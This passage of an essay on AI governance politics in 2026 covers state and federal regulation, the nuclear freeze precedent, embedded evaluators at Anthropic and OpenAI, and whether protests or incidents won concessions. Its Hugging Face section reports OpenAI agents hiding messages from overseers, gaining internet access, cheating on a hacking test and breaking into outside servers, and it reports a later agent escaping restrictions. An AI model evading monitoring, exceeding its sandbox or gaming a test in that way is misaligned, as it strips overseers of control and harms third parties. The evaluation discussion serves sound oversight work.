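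Amodei proposed legislation at the end of November, and leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for limits on the same day. Sacks nevertheless made a familiar charge against Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture," according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The term means that an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The suspicion has some basis, because large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones, and Anthropic's own draft bill in October let evaluators certify themselves. But a compulsory wait between generations of models would burden the leading companies most, so they would be unlikely to propose it as a way to capture a regulator.

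Sacks had been slightly more accommodating about that October draft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies." He objected that the bill applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold start-ups would eventually reach. Campaigners could test this objection by proposing a threshold that rises over time. If Sacks still opposed the bill, they could fairly conclude that the threshold was not his main problem with it.

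None of these objections relies on secret information or on China, so securitization does not fully explain the White House's resistance. Sacks did connect regulation to the race before the June order. In a post quoted by NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*, he wrote that winning the race required clearing "bureaucratic hurdles" put up by state legislatures and Washington politicians.

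AI company leaders have access to the White House, but not necessarily influence there. By October, lawmakers and White House officials saw them as a serious political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). This could create an opening for people who want similar rules but own no shares in an AI company.

Congress will be more open from January 2027, when the Democrats who won November's elections take over. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor the outgoing Congress was in a hurry to act. The new majority can immediately choose committee chairs, hold hearings and demand documents such as the secret framework, all without the president's signature. Passing a law is much harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A binding law therefore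 needs either Trump's consent or the votes of many Republicans.

Some Republicans may be willing to restrict AI. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to federal testing. The following month, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Open disagreement among Republicans about the demand itself is a sign of receptivity. It also means that a campaign could lose the votes it needs if Republicans see it as an arm of the Democratic Party.

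The states have gone furthest in passing binding laws. Each law covers every large developer that does business in the state, and no state had to declare an emergency to pass one.

| Where | What it has done or can do | To whom it is open | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Restrict models; bring companies together | Company heads, security officials and opponents of regulation | Prefers voluntary measures |
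| Congress from January 2027 | Hearings, subpoenas, budgets and bills | Advocates, experts and company staff with evidence | Senate rules and the president's veto |
| California | Safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for some whistleblowers, since January 2026 | Experts and advocates with limited demands | Industry's economic importance |
| New York | Safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Legislators and advocates who want faster reporting | Pressure to match California |
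| Illinois | Yearly independent audits, from 2028 | Supporters of outside checks, including some companies | Time for opponents to block the law |

California's record shows how much the content of a demand matters. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which drew on their report and relied mainly on disclosure. His successor, who takes office in January 2027, may see the issue differently.

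New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Illinois went further and became the first state to require outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws limits the pace of development.

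The federal government is trying to weaken the states' position. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a December 2025 order that set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied it to federal grants. The next month, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House has also proposed a federal framework that would override them, but Congress has not enacted it.

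Congress has so far resisted White House efforts to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Senators had various reasons, including child safety and musicians' rights, so the vote does not show that 99 of them wanted limits on frontier AI, only that the White House cannot assume its own party will help it override the states.

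### How the nuclear freeze campaign reached a closed field

Campaigners have previously challenged a security establishment over a technology that officials considered essential for competing with a hostile power. In 1980, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand the demand without access to classified information. Because it applied to both countries, it also answered the objection that the United States would fall behind.

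The nuclear freeze campaign grew first in places that the federal government did not control. Town meetings in New England endorsed the freeze, and in 1982 voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums. In June that year, about a million people marched in New York. Two days later, police arrested more than 1,600 people who were blocking the United Nations missions of countries with nuclear weapons. The blockaders were the campaign's radical flank in their methods, but Reagan's officials considered the freeze itself a radical demand.

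Arms-control experts helped turn the protest into proposals for Congress. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the sociologist David Meyer argues that Reagan had shut out many specialists who had influenced earlier presidents, and that they looked for allies outside the government. Securitization thus led some of the movement's best advocates to join it. They could answer technical questions that most marchers could not, such as how satellites would detect cheating.

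Reagan responded in November 1982 by saying that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement. The FBI reported the following year that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. The accusation does not seem to have hurt the movement much in Congress, perhaps because Republicans such as Senator Mark Hatfield had also sponsored the freeze.

In August 1982, the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained 26 seats that November, and the House passed a resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The Republican Senate defeated it in October. Even the House victory was limited, because the resolution was nonbinding and members voted to fund the new MX missile three weeks after passing it. A group of moderate Democrats had supported the missile in return for a promise that Reagan would be more flexible in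 arms talks.

Meyer concludes that politicians adopted the nuclear freeze movement's language while weakening its demand, but some of their concessions were real. In 1985, Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted, and stopped tests of anti-satellite weapons against targets in space. Congress could do this without Reagan agreeing to a freeze because it controlled the funding. It can't limit private AI companies in the same way, because they get most of their money from investors and customers.

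### How far historians credit the freeze with Reagan's change of course

Reagan took office opposed to the existing arms-control treaties, but in December 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), Lawrence Wittner gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit. One of his sources is Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from 1983 to 1985, who recalled that the White House saw the nuclear freeze campaign as a serious threat to Reagan's re-election and to its weapons programme in Congress. McFarlane had little reason to flatter the protesters, though he was speaking long afterwards.

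In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), a study of several Cold War periods, Jeffrey Knopf reached the more limited conclusion that protest helped bring American governments to the negotiating table. The dates fit this reasonably well, since Reagan proposed new talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, as support for the freeze was rising. But agreeing to talk commits a government to less than agreeing to a treaty does, and those talks produced no treaty while Reagan was president.

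In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer dates the turn in Reagan's Soviet policy to January 1984, when he began to speak of a shared interest in avoiding war. She attributes it mainly to his alarm at how easily a war might start, after a NATO exercise in November 1983 frightened some Soviet officials. She does not think the coming election fully explains it. Other historians emphasise Reagan's long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons, his military build-up, or Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, after the freeze campaign had passed its peak.

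The movement probably brought negotiations forward and helped Congress restrict some weapons, but any explanation of the 1987 treaty must also include Gorbachev. Reagan was also more receptive than most protesters believed. In October 1983, after watching a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, he wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed." The diary was private, so campaigners at the time could judge how receptive he was only from his speeches, which still called for more missiles.

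## Which organisations could be the moderate partner on AI

A company or government that agrees to limit AI still needs an organisation to settle with. Evaluators can check what a company does, and policy institutes write proposals for officials. Legislative advocates lobby for particular laws, while campaigners try to win over the public. Besides METR, ControlAI and PauseAI, the main candidates are:

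- Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers
- the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute where Alaga and Schuett wrote *Coordinated Pausing*
- the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank in Washington
- Encode, which began as a youth movement and now promotes state and federal AI laws
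- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies Congress and is led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman
- the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause and a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence

| Organisation | Main demand | Access | Funding | Independence from AI companies | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
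| METR | Evidence about risk, made public | Staff inside Anthropic; agreement with OpenAI | Donations, plus free use of companies' models | Takes no company money but has close social ties | None |
| Apollo Research | Deep access for evaluators, and influence on decisions | Team inside OpenAI | Grants; also markets a monitoring product | AI developers may be customers | None |
| GovAI | No single demand | Officials and company policy staff | Mainly foundations | Its founder now works at Google DeepMind | None |
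| IAPS | No single demand | Officials and congressional staff | Mainly foundations | Fairly strong | None |
| Encode | Safety laws | State and federal legislators | Foundations and donors | Strong; OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025 | Young volunteers |
| ARI | Federal safety rules | Congress | Donations | Its president also helps run a political group that Anthropic funds | Few |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | British MPs and peers, some American legislators | Donations | Strong | People who write to their representatives |
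| FLI | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Politicians in both American parties | Mainly one very large cryptocurrency gift | A co-founder was an early investor in Anthropic | Signatories of its letters |
| PauseAI | A global pause | A few legislators | Mostly individual donors | Strong | Volunteers in local groups |

Few of these organisations have both good access and many followers. Encode perhaps comes closest to a moderate partner for a government. It co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and then the milder SB 53, which he signed. Encode accepted less than it first asked for, and its demand was specific enough for a governor to grant. But it could not have promised Newsom that anyone else would stop campaigning.

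### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are the clearest example of a concession a company has made through an outside body. Amodei promised them in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had workspace and company equipment, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams do.

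Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories the two sides defined in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs to them. These terms are better than the previous ones, under which Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of the company's own account of its risks, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic let METR publish the review and made no redactions.

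Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not seem to meet this standard, because it sells services based on Anthropic's models.

METR's first large assessment under high access began before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive direct access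 to the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and its benchmark estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant, but points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

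Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is sensible for anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. METR was at least able to say that the redactions existed and describe the ones that mattered to its conclusions.

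A committee of British MPs then asked for the missing evidence. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide either the omitted information or the unredacted report. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. METR may satisfy Anthropic as a partner without fully satisfying a government, because legislators have to take METR's word for what it saw.

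### What OpenAI's agents showed about access

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published a brief investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. An outsider could not have learned this by testing a finished model, because such an investigation needs records of what the agents did and wrote, which companies do not normally show outsiders.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws the same lesson. Evaluators used to receive the final version of a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test.

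The investigation does not show that OpenAI would have opened its records without a public scandal. A company in trouble has a strong reason to let investigators in, because people are more likely to believe their findings than its own. Embedded evaluators, however, are supposed to have access before anything goes wrong.

OpenAI took a step toward this on 16 November, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place six people in OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish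 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

That last rule could remove some of the most useful evidence, because employees often know about undocumented problems. But it also lets Apollo draw attention to a refusal, which would be awkward for OpenAI.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI's agreements with them fall short of Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and linked the agreements to the White House Accord instead. OpenAI's partners also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks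 its role looks much like contract work.

### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) says he thinks METR cannot seriously restrain Anthropic. Gyges objects first to METR's social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from an audit.

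The financial ties are less direct. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. Gyges adds that METR grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the foundation expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

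METR now has other supporters, including the British government's AI Security Institute and several large American foundations. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a single donor has less power over it than Gyges's account of its origins might suggest. But Anthropic earned about that much in nine hours at its third-quarter rate, and METR had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote. It can examine a few important questions but can't monitor all of Anthropic.

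Karpf expects the difference in pay to undermine embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thinks evaluators who sit beside its employees and do similar work for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for those jobs. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to avoid making enemies. METR could reduce this risk by barring its staff from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it, though that might make recruiting them harder.

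We can judge capture partly by what METR has published. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and framing of a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa adds that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, but admitted in the private version that it plausibly was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

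These findings show that the organisation does not simply approve whatever its host does, but they are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because news of rapid acceleration supports Amodei's own case for slowing down. AP (2026) reported the acceleration finding alongside calls for a slowdown, and White told the MPs that Anthropic broadly agreed with it. A finding that Anthropic had broken a promise would test the relationship more.

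Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. This may be the most important problem for a deal, though Gyges considers it the least important. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors only because the government requires them. If METR found that Anthropic had broken an agreement, it could tell the public but not impose a penalty. Journalists and legislators would ask why if Anthropic expelled METR, but Anthropic might prefer those questions to a damaging report.

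### Certification without followers

An evaluator has no supporters to call off, so it can reduce the pressure on a company only by changing what other people believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects criticism of its safety record to cost it $10 million, and that admitting METR would reassure enough customers and legislators to cut this by 20%. Admitting METR would then save the company $2 million, which is worthwhile if the loss of secrecy costs $1 million. But the company would still refuse a pause that cost it $30 million, even if METR's certificate could remove the whole $10 million.

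The value of a certificate also depends on what METR can certify with current science. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the research can support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove.

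Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to deal with this by having developers make specific claims that evaluators can test. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether the company's monitors would detect this. Apollo warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the published terms at Anthropic or OpenAI lets an evaluator stop a training run.

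PauseAI can call off its own protests and ControlAI can stop asking people to contact their representatives, but neither campaign group can verify what happens inside a company. They also can't stop pressure from other groups. PauseAI has no control over Stop AI, whose founders it expelled, so a company that settled with PauseAI would probably still face blockades by Stop AI.

Policy institutes have neither followers nor embedded staff. They are useful to officials mainly because they can turn a vague promise into rules, as in GovAI's work on coordinated pausing. An institute could draft the terms of a deal, but it would be odd to call it a party to that deal.

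### Partners that governments could accept

A company mostly wants a partner whose approval outsiders will believe. A government official also wants help wording a law, evidence to justify it, and some sign that voters care.

Evaluators can provide the evidence. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate about the Hugging Face incident, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also testified there. METR advises the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. These relationships make it a respectable adviser to almost any government, but it doesn't represent a large group of voters, so a politician who ignored it would lose few votes.

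Encode and ARI can help with the wording. ARI's letter asking the White House to publish its secret testing framework was polite and specific, and its request was easy to grant. ARI's weakness is that Carson also helps to lead Public First, a network of political groups that support tighter AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of those groups in February 2026. The donation does not show that Anthropic dictates ARI's positions, but David Sacks already calls Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, and he could make the same charge against a law that ARI had negotiated.

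OpenAI made a similar accusation about Encode. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed the group to look for signs that Musk was behind its criticism. The dispute probably made Encode less welcome at OpenAI but more credible to legislators who wanted a law the companies had not written. Conflict with a company may therefore make a group a better partner for a government.

ControlAI and FLI are better at showing that voters care. Steve Bannon and leading AI scientists both signed FLI's 2025 statement, and such broad support matters in a Congress where neither party can easily pass a law alone. Their demand for a ban on superintelligence is harder to grant, because a government that banned it alone would still worry about foreign rivals. They could become moderate partners if they accepted a smaller measure, such as a compulsory waiting period, as a first step.

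### Elmore's charge of capture

Holly Elmore of PauseAI believes cooperation with AI companies has corrupted much of the AI safety community. In her view, many of its members want to belong to a technological elite and fear losing their legitimacy if they openly oppose the companies. She thinks working with an AI company should be painful even when done for an important reason, and that people should look for excuses to avoid it.

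Her argument does not require bribery or even bad faith. People tend to adopt the views of those they work and socialise with, and someone who hopes for another meeting will phrase a criticism gently. After a few years, a moderate may sincerely come to believe that a pause is unrealistic. We would expect this to happen under the conditions Gyges describes, with shared offices, funders and former colleagues.

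The case for working as a moderate is that some work requires access to the AI companies. Without it, METR could not have examined how OpenAI's agents reasoned and worked together, or compared Anthropic's private estimate of acceleration with its public one. Campaigners now use such findings, and PauseAI would have less evidence that the companies are moving too fast if every evaluator had refused to deal with them.

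Elmore's charge applies more strongly to what people ask for than to what they find out. Some of her critics have argued for waiting to demand a pause, because a pause would achieve more once AI had greatly accelerated its own development, and an early demand might alienate people who would support a later one. Elmore answers that nobody can time a political demand so precisely, and that people have to hear about a pause for years before they will support it. METR's estimate makes waiting harder to defend because AI-driven acceleration is no longer hypothetical, though Anthropic is nowhere near the tenfold acceleration one of her critics imagined. Moderates who planned to ask for a pause later should be able to say what would make them ask.

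METR's staff have also worried about giving false comfort. They have tried to correct the impression that METR oversees all the companies and would warn the public of anything alarming. It is much harder for a company to hide behind an evaluator that says plainly what it could not see. This only partly answers Elmore's charge, since the evaluator still lends the company some credibility by working with it.

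### Whether Anthropic can be the moderate itself

Amodei sometimes seems to be seeking the role of moderate partner. His position is between those who want to race and those who want to stop, and he has better access to officials than any campaigner. He now proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing frontier AI development. White answered the MPs' request for evidence partly by pointing to Amodei's essays.

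Karpf, who does not want Amodei to set the pace, argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already performs, and these would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could instead hold companies liable for harm much more aggressively.

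This argument is convincing about who should write the rules, but less so as an objection to the rules themselves, since a requirement can suit Anthropic and still be good. The proposed waiting period would also slow Anthropic down, which does not fit the claim that everything in the plan is to its advantage.

ControlAI's complaint is different. In 2026, after Anthropic called for a mechanism that would allow a globally coordinated pause, ControlAI staff stressed that it had not called for a pause itself. They argued that the world has to restrict developing superintelligence, not only releasing it. They also thought that if democracies joined forces to build superintelligence first, everyone would still have to cut corners, and a losing country might attack before its rival gained a decisive advantage. A reader defended Amodei, who had compared AI to aircraft and asked for a power to block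 unsafe models.

The powers Amodei describes in his November essay would address part of this complaint, because they would cover training inside a company as well as releases. The rest of the complaint still applies, because he still rejects a halt and wants democracies to stay ahead.

Whatever Amodei's motives, Anthropic cannot be the moderate partner in a deal about its own conduct, because it cannot call off anyone's protest and few people would trust it to certify itself. It can be an influential ally, as sympathetic politicians were for earlier movements, and its support may persuade Congress that a rule is workable. The movement would still need its own representative to object if the final rule were weak.

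### Deals on testing, pacing and a halt

METR and Apollo Research have already made testing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. A government could make a stronger deal with Encode or ARI by passing a law that guaranteed evaluators access, paid them from public funds or a levy, and prevented companies from expelling them. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators. The proposal will be more useful if it includes a way for a public body, such as a parliamentary committee or the AI Security Institute, to see what Anthropic redacts from the evaluators' reports.

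METR could certify a deal on pacing but probably could not negotiate one. Verifying a waiting period would be much easier than verifying that a model was safe. During its assessment, METR used the dates when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, and an evaluator would need similar records to check that the company had waited 14 days before using a new model in its research. METR also works with OpenAI, so it might check both companies, much like the single auditor in one version of Alaga and Schuett's plan. But no organisation could both demand a longer wait and persuade much of the public to accept the result. Encode and ARI could negotiate with Congress over a law requiring a longer wait, but they would need the support of campaigners such as ControlAI, who might consider 60 or 90 days far too short.

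No organisation could get a company to agree to a lasting halt, because no company could maintain one for long by itself. FLI and ControlAI could help a government defend a halt to its voters, but the government would want a promise from China, which neither group can provide. METR could not certify such a promise at present either. It lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but none with a Chinese developer.

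## Whether radical protest explains what AI companies and governments have conceded

Protests against AI grew in 2026, and AI companies began to delay some of their work. If radicals helped cause those delays, we should find signs in the timing, the reasons executives gave, and the differences between companies.

### Protests and concessions in order

Stop AI's early protests were small. In February 2025, police arrested three protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer. The group wants a permanent international ban on AI as capable as humans, which OpenAI could not grant alone.

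That September, Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters and asked the company to stop racing toward general intelligence. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that the strikes attracted press coverage but no response from either company.

By autumn 2026 the protests were broader. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, held rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses to call for a freeze on AI development and for rules from Congress. But KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. In London, PauseAI drew about 1,000 people on 21 November, and hundreds joined another march on 5 December (Mills, *Extinction Rebellion Targets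 Downing Street Over AI*, 2026).

| Date | Nonviolent protest | Incident or disclosure | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Blockade of OpenAI | – | – |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | – | California enacts SB 53 |
| March–April 2026 | "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco | Anthropic reveals that its Mythos model can find hidden security flaws | – |
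| June 2026 | – | Anthropic warns that AI may soon build its own successors | Trump's order on testing models before release |
| July 2026 | – | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses some training; Illinois requires audits |
| August 2026 | – | OpenAI finds that its Astra model may be critically dangerous | OpenAI slows work on Astra |
| September 2026 | – | Another OpenAI agent escapes | OpenAI pauses training again; Amodei promises embedded evaluators; six companies sign the White House Accord |
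| October 2026 | Rallies in 50 cities | – | METR's team starts work inside Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Protest at Anthropic (19th), London rally (21st), hunger strike at Anthropic (from 23rd) | – | OpenAI signs agreements with evaluators (16th); Anthropic announces a waiting period and a delay (30th) |

### Threats and violence

The table leaves out three episodes because violence, or the threat of it, may affect a company differently from a blockade. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI members said they knew of no specific threat, and no attack followed. Stop AI had expelled the man after he allegedly assaulted another member, and it warned the authorities and AI companies about him.

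On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing.

Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near the house. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, counts this as a second attack, but the authorities had linked only the first to hatred of AI. Fortune (2026) cautioned that it was unclear whether Altman was the target of the shot.

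Altman responded by publishing a photograph of his family, which he hoped would deter another attacker. He also called for sharing AI's benefits more widely, according to IANS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Links Molotov Attack On Home* (2026). OpenAI did not pause any training until more than three months later.

The attack did more obvious harm to the moderates. Holly Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she faced questions about the suspect when she landed. There is no sign that any legislator cancelled a meeting, but she had to divide her attention between the demonstration and the questions. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public server in about two years and had never held a role or attended an event. It complained that some commentators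 were using the attack to discredit peaceful campaigners.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main rival explanation for the concessions is a series of failures inside the companies. The most important began at OpenAI in May 2026, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was training and testing agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. Many of these agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

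Some agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a system OpenAI used to install software. They could also make that system connect to the internet for them. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed.

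By 8 July, the agents had built a new message board. They were attempting a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and they began to search other companies' systems for help. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials publicly visible online. Agents then used these and several unknown security flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but they kept going because they thought the test also checked how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

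Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its agents were responsible. It then paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused any development over safety before. According to Axios, Altman said that the incident had forced the pause and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally."

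OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. In August, it could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." This qualifies Altman's account, but both reasons concern the capabilities of OpenAI's models rather than protest.

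The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, another agent got around its restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

### Whether concessions followed protests or incidents

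OpenAI's first pause came about 17 months after the arrests at its offices, but less than two weeks after its monitoring detected the agents. The second pause came within five days of the second escape. Two pauses so soon after incidents are less likely to be a coincidence than one.

OpenAI's concessions also match the incidents. The company isolated its tests more thoroughly, monitored its models' reasoning more closely, and told staff to stop a training run if they could not explain an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI meant these changes to prevent another break-in, although they did not stop the escape in September. The changes did not bring the company closer to the permanent ban that Stop AI wanted.

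Governments also seem to have responded mainly to what AI models could do. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 during the hunger strikes of September 2025, but in 2024 he had already asked for the expert report behind it. According to Axios, the Mythos disclosure of April 2026 pushed the Trump administration into overseeing the release of new models. *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Lieu's office, likewise links lawmakers' proposals, including an AI Kill Switch Act, to recent security incidents.

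Protest and concessions may also have increased together because the same events caused both. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about the danger, PauseAI volunteers organised an emergency demonstration, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Incidents and insiders' warnings could thus prompt protests and also persuade executives to slow down, even if the executives ignored the protests.

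### The best case for the radicals

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, announced on 30 November, fits the radical flank claim better than OpenAI's pauses do. On 19 November, protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Four days later, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike there with much the same demand (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). The waiting period looks like a preemptive concession because it grants a small part of what the radicals want.

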